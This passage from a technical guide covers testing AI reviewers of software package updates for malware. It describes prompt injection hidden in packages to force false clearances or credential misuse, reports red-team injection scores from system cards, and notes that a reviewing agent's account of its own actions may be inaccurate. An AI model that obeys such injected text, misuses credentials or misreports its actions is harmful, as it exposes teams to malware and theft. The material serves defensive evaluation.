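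People may review more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Part of the difference may be that plans need changing more often, but users don't approve everything they see. A team can therefore send a person only the updates that raise a specific question.

If that person sees only the reviewer's summary, a false clearance will probably mislead them too. An ordinary program should collect the following from the registry, the package and the other checks:

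- the version's age, its publisher, and whether its publisher or provenance differs from the last version's
- new dependencies, install scripts, compiled files and network addresses
- the lines that any check flagged, with the code around them
- the files the package opened and the addresses it contacted in the sandbox
- anything that no check could read
- the author's explanation, labelled as such.

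The program should show the AI verdict after this evidence. It can also display a specific question, such as why a date library needs to read environment variables, instead of only an "approve" button. No study cited here tested this layout, but it gives the person a chance to notice a mistake in the verdict.

### A policy for three kinds of update

Suppose the team behind the shortdate application adopts the policy in this table. The rules compare an update, including its provenance, with the version in use.

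| Step | Routine update | Urgent security fix | Update with a new install script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | three days | none for the version named in the advisory | three days |
| Rules | any find goes to a person | any find goes to a person | the new script always goes to a person |
| AI review | must return "clear" | must return "clear", ahead of other updates | must return "clear" after reading the script and every file it runs |
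| Sandbox | no unexplained files or connections | same | same, with the script blocked and then allowed |
| Person | only if a check raises a question | always | always |
| Merge | automatic if every check passes | by the person | by the person, who approves the script separately |

Once the three days are over for a routine update, the program looks for malware reports and confirms that the registry still offers the version before starting the other checks. shortdate 2.4.1 would have to pass all of them, so even if its README misled the AI into clearing it, the missing provenance or a new network address could still send it to a person. The AI verdict matters most for malware that leaves no such traces, such as dormant code added by a trusted maintainer. One false clearance could let that malware through, so a team that handles payments or medical records may want a person to also approve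 routine updates to its most sensitive dependencies.

An update counts as an urgent security fix only if a published advisory lists the version that contains the fix, even if the release notes describe the update as urgent. For shortdate 2.4.2, the program lifts the waiting period for that version alone and immediately alerts a person, who compares the change with the advisory. Removing the code that collects credentials matches the advisory, but a new connection to another server needs an explanation. If the attacker also controls the maintainer's GitHub account, the advisory could be false, which is one more reason for a person to read the code. If the AI reviewer can't finish, the update follows the route for incomplete reviews, with priority.

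Suppose shortdate 2.5 then adds an install script, supposedly to compile a faster date parser. npm skips the script, and the team's program shows the person the script's full text and the files it runs. The person first checks whether shortdate works without the script. If it does, the team can take the update and leave the script blocked. If the application needs the compiled parser, the person approves the script for this exact version, and the rule for changed scripts requires a new approval if a later release alters it. If an urgent fix arrives with a new script, the team follows the same procedure without the three-day wait, and the script stays blocked until someone has read it.

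## Testing the reviewer and calculating whether it lowers the risk

The policy for shortdate lets a routine update merge automatically once every check passes, so the team needs to know how often its AI reviewer returns "clear" for malware. The team can't get that rate from published scores, because it also depends on the team's instructions, preprocessing and tools. The team has to run its whole pipeline on updates it already knows are malicious or benign.

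### The same updates with and without injected text

Hijacked versions of real packages make the best malicious samples, because they account for nearly all the recorded exposure. Ordinary updates of the same packages can serve as the benign samples. Some samples should be newer than the model. Its training data may include reports of the axios compromise, for example, so the model could flag version 1.14.1 because of its name rather than its contents.

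The team then copies every update and adds text aimed at the reviewer to the copy, changing nothing else. The added text should cover the different outcomes an attacker might want, such as a false clearance, a refusal or a misused tool. This produces four groups, each of which measures something different:

| Update | Without injected text | With injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | how much malware the reviewer normally misses | how much it misses under attack |
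| Benign | how often it blocks good updates | whether it reacts to the text alone |

The test should include benign updates with injected text. If the reviewer flags all of those as well as all the malicious ones, it may be reacting to the text without having found any malware. It could then miss the same malware if it came with a false description that contained no command. The framing experiment had a similar problem, since models that flagged nearly everything seemed hard to persuade.

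The team should compare the results update by update. If the reviewer flags 80 of 100 malicious updates without the text and 78 with it, the text may have hidden two of them, or it may have hidden twelve and exposed ten others. In the second case, an attacker would copy whatever hid the twelve.

A model can also give different verdicts on the same input, so each update needs several runs, each in a new session. Say the team runs 50 malicious updates 20 times each and gets 60 misses in 1,000 runs, or 6 percent. Those misses might be spread across all 50 updates, or they might come from three updates that the reviewer misses every time. The second pattern is more useful to an attacker, who can find one of those three in private and rely on the reviewer to miss it again.

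For each group, the team should record four results separately:

- missed malware, the share of malicious updates that the reviewer called clear
- false alarms, the share of benign updates that it called malicious
- coverage, the share of updates for which it finished the analysis
- unauthorised actions, meaning any command, message or connection that the review did not call for.

A single score would hide some failures. If the reviewer finishes reading 70 of 100 malicious updates and flags 63, it has missed 7, or 10 percent of those it read. If the pipeline also lets the 30 unread updates pass, 37 of the 100 get through. The CASHEWS false negative rates, for example, depend on counting unread files as harmless.

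An ordinary program should log the unauthorised actions, because the model's account of what it did may be wrong or incomplete. The team can also give the agent a fake credential that gives no access but raises an alert when anyone uses it. The team should count attempts that the sandbox blocked too, because they show that the model followed the text and that only the sandbox prevented harm.

### What 50 trials without a failure show

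Suppose the team tests 50 malicious updates with injected text, once each, and the reviewer flags them all. That doesn't mean its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent trials is

(1 − p)⁵⁰.

For p = 0.06 this is about 0.045, so a reviewer that misses 6 percent of such updates would still pass the test about once in 22 attempts. Setting the chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

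p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or about 6 percent.

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, also gives 6 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes almost 3,000.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same update usually aren't. For example, VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If further attempts had been independent, about 98 percent of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts. In fact, only 78.6 percent had succeeded after 200, presumably because the attack never worked in some scenarios and worked quickly in others. A team therefore learns much less from running ten updates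 five times each than from running 50 different updates.

All 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment. A team that saw only that result might have thought the model was immune.

### Detection without an attack

An attacker doesn't need to manipulate a reviewer that already misses ordinary malware, so the team should check basic detection first. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 12 open models. They collected 370 malicious and 3,700 benign packages from PyPI. Running every model on all of them would have cost too much, so the detection test used one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 benign packages. They tried five ways of prompting and up to three randomness settings, which produced 19,570 replies.

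They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of malicious files that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A score of 1 means that the model flagged every malicious file and no benign ones. The averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, but most models' scores also depended heavily on the settings, as these five show:

| Model | Average F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
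| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-3 Coder | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The prompt mattered far more than the randomness setting. A plain request for a verdict gave the best average, 0.74. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which often helps with other tasks, lowered the average to 0.23. According to Ryan and colleagues, a model that called every file malicious would have scored 0.14. A team should test the exact prompt it plans to use, and choose that prompt on different packages from those in the final test. Otherwise it may pick a prompt that did well on the test packages only by luck.

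Most of the errors were false alarms. Recall was below 0.5 in only 1.6 percent of the combinations of model and settings, while precision was below 0.5 in 51 percent. A model that caught all ten malicious files would have a precision below 0.5 if it also flagged more than ten of the 93 benign ones.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in this test, because far fewer than one in ten real updates are malicious. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 2 percent of benign files would have produced about two false alarms in the test. At the same rate, a team that receives 200 updates a week would get about 208 false alarms a year and spend about 69 hours on them, at 20 minutes each. Only a few of the year's warnings would concern real malware.

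The study is too small to show how much malware the best models miss. Even a model that caught all ten malicious files might miss up to 26 percent of such files, by the calculation used for the 50 trials. The packages were also unusually short. Half the malicious ones had no more than 36 lines of code, and none of the benign ones had more than 260. A team today would choose newer models, which probably do better, but a real update can be far longer and may hide a few malicious lines among thousands of legitimate ones.

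In a second test, on all 370 malicious packages, the models had to name the signs that made each package malicious. They missed 59 percent of these signs, including 79 percent of the suspicious dependencies and 77 percent of the conditions that limit when malware runs. Missing a suspicious dependency would matter in an attack like the one on axios, which relied on an added dependency. The models also missed 88 percent of the cases in which harmless-looking features served as a cover. The researchers explain that if code does what its documentation describes, a model can't tell a legitimate feature from a malicious one. They recommend using models to pick out packages for people to examine, but not to explain what the malware does.

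Testing single files also leaves out attacks that are spread across a package. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for these attacks. A language model labels what each function does, and a second model, designed for networks of linked items, judges the package from how its functions and files connect. Gao and colleagues report that the detector consistently beat language models working alone. But the language model also summarises the package's documentation, so the package author's claims can still influence the result.

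### Current scores for resisting prompt injection

AI companies publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, which they release with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a fixed set of 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, selected attacks that had worked against several models. Without safeguards specific to prompt injection, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1. The chance was 0.3 percent in coding tasks and zero in tasks that used other software tools. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

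Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. It trained on the 40 coding scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version that trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results for both versions and for the fixed collection. The last row adds probes, a safeguard that inspects what the model's tools return before the model acts on it.

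| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection, chance of success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| First version of Shade, share of attempts that succeed | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% |
| Stronger version, share of attempts that succeed | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger version, with probes | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% |

OpenAI's published scores are similar to those for the first version of Shade, though the tests differ too much for a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77 percent for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol hidden in material the model processed, compared with about 0.05 percent for direct attacks typed by the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol. The score in the title implies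 that about 2.9 percent of hidden attacks succeeded. Hidden attacks are the ones that matter for package review, so a team should ignore the much better score for direct attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Both companies have released newer models since these tests, so a team should look up the scores for the version it uses.

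None of these numbers measures how often a package reviewer fails. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The tests mostly measure whether hidden text can make an agent do something the user did not ask for, and are less informative about false claims. The coding results are the closest match because the model reads files that an attacker has written, but an agent that writes code isn't checking them for malice.

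Anthropic's safety filters further complicate package review because they can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they detect content related to cyberattacks. This happened to 95 percent of the answered requests in the first Shade test of Fable 5.1 and to about 64 percent in the second. Every successful attack in both tests was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in the second test, and none of the attacks in them succeeded.

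A malware reviewer might trigger the same filter often, since its job is to read malicious code. A team that selects Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection could then get many of its most important verdicts from Opus 4.8. Where the provider reports which model answered, the team should record the model with each verdict and calculate a separate failure rate for each. The team shouldn't assume that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8, because the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests there.

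### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Opus 5 resisted more than 97 percent of attempts by the first version of the attacker Shade, but only 9 percent by the second. The model and the 40 scenarios were the same in both tests, so the earlier score partly reflected the first version's limits.

A fixed collection of attacks has this problem from the start because the attacks don't change in response to the model under test. Developers can train new models to resist known attacks, which raises scores even if the models remain weak against other wordings. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached top scores on the commonly used tests, so it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

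The problem also affects AI code review. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks that adapted to the reviewer could get vulnerable code approved more often than earlier attacks did.

The stronger Shade results probably exaggerate the danger for most teams. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and they risk detection with every attempt. This reasoning applies less to a team that uses a public review tool with its standard instructions, because an attacker can practice on a private copy. A setup with custom instructions and preprocessing is harder to copy, although an attack developed on one system often works on others.

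A fixed test set is useful for checking whether a new model or prompt has made the reviewer worse. The team also needs a second test, run in an isolated copy of the pipeline, in which an authorised tester tries to mislead the reviewer and adjusts after each failure. The team should report how many attempts the tester made and what they knew about the system, because an hour of failed attacks is only weak evidence that the reviewer is hard to mislead. The team should also keep some packages out of both tests while it improves the reviewer, and use them only for the final measurement.

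### How many malicious updates get through

Once the team has measured its reviewer, it can estimate the effect on its own projects. In an invented example, four malicious updates reach the team each year, and its existing checks stop 75 percent of them. An AI reviewer normally catches 80 percent of malicious updates, but only 30 percent if all of them contain text that works against it.

| Checks in use | Calculation | Malicious updates that get through each year |
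|---|---|---|
| Existing checks alone | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |
| Reviewer added, no injection | 4 × 0.25 × 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Reviewer added, with injection | 4 × 0.25 × 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Reviewer instead of the existing checks, no injection | 4 × 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer instead of the existing checks, with injection | 4 × 0.70 | 2.8 |

Adding the reviewer to the existing checks helps even when injection has made it much less effective, because it still stops some malicious updates that the other checks miss. Replacing those checks with the reviewer slightly reduces the number of malicious updates that get through in a test without injection, but nearly triples it when attackers use injection.

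Most malicious packages contain no text aimed at an AI, so the real figure for a replacement would lie between 0.8 and 2.8. If a share s of the malicious updates contains text that works, the reviewer's overall catch rate is

0.8 − 0.5s.

This falls below the existing checks' 75 percent once s exceeds 10 percent, so replacing them with the reviewer would make things worse if more than one in ten malicious updates contained effective injected text. Attackers would have more reason to include such text once teams relied on the reviewer alone.

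### If the checks miss the same malware

The calculation for an added reviewer assumes that it catches 80 percent of the malware that the other checks miss, just as it catches 80 percent of all malware. This may be too optimistic, since heavily disguised code is hard for both rules and models. The formula for two AI reviewers also works here if it allows for different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, with ρ again standing for the correlation:

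m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the number that gets through rises from 0.2 to 0.37 a year without injection, and from 0.7 to 0.90 with it. In the worst case, where the errors overlap as much as possible, it rises to 0.8 without injection and 1 with it. The reviewer might also do better than independence predicts if it is good at catching what the rules miss, such as readable code that doesn't belong in a date library.

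To check the assumption, the team can run both the existing checks and the reviewer on the same 100 malicious updates. Suppose the existing checks miss 25. If the errors are independent, the reviewer should miss about five of those. If it misses 12, it catches 52 percent of the updates that the existing checks miss, instead of 80 percent, and 0.48 malicious updates get through each year. With only 25 updates, the estimate is rough, and the true share that the reviewer misses could plausibly be from about 28 to 69 percent. The team should therefore collect more examples of malware that its existing checks have missed, even if such malware is a small part of what attackers publish.

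None of these correlations can push the number above 1, as long as the existing checks still stop the same three updates. That condition can fail when the checks include people, who may read less carefully once an AI has cleared an update. Under injection, with the reviewer catching 30 percent, the total exceeds 1 if

4 × (1 − e) × 0.70 > 1,

where e is the share that the existing checks stop. This happens when e falls below about 64 percent. A drop of 11 percentage points in the older checks would thus cancel the whole benefit of the reviewer.

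### When the reviewer's credentials add a new risk

The calculation so far applies to a reviewer that can only return a verdict. A reviewing agent that can take other actions can cause harm even if the update is never merged.

Let q be the share of malicious updates whose text succeeds in misusing the agent's credentials. With injection, an update gets through both the existing checks and the reviewer with probability 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. If misuse is independent of whether the update gets through, the share that causes neither kind of harm is (1 − 0.175)(1 − q), so the yearly number of harmful updates is

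4 × [1 − 0.825(1 − q)].

Without the reviewer the number is 1. The reviewer makes things worse when

0.825(1 − q) < 0.75, or q > 1 − 0.75/0.825 ≈ 0.091.

The added agent therefore raises the total risk if misuse succeeds in more than about 9 percent of malicious updates. If injection didn't lower the agent's catch rate, this threshold would be about 21 percent.

This independence assumption may also be wrong, because text that persuades the agent to misuse a credential may well persuade it to clear the update too. When more updates cause both kinds of harm, fewer updates cause harm in total, so the limit rises, reaching 25 percent at the greatest possible overlap. If no update causes both, the total is 0.7 + 4q and the limit drops to 7.5 percent. The limit is also 7.5 percent if the team counts a merged update and a stolen credential as two incidents even when one update causes both.

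The order of the checks also matters. The formula assumes that the agent reads all four malicious updates. If it reads only updates that have passed the existing checks, it sees only one of the four, which would have got through without it. The number of harmful updates then can't rise above 1, whatever the value of q.

The harm from that one update could still be worse. Suppose credential theft harms the team five times as much as one merged malicious update. With the agent running last, the expected yearly harm, measured in merged updates, is 0.7 + 5q, which exceeds 1 once q is above 6 percent. The real multiple depends on what the credentials give access to.

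The injection scores in the system cards can't be used as a value for q, because none of the tests measures credential theft from a package reviewer. A team could estimate q by running its own test with fake credentials. Showing that q is below 9 percent with 95 percent confidence takes at least 32 independent trials without a theft, and the result would hold only for attacks like those in the test. Giving the agent no credentials worth stealing usually takes less work than running such a test.
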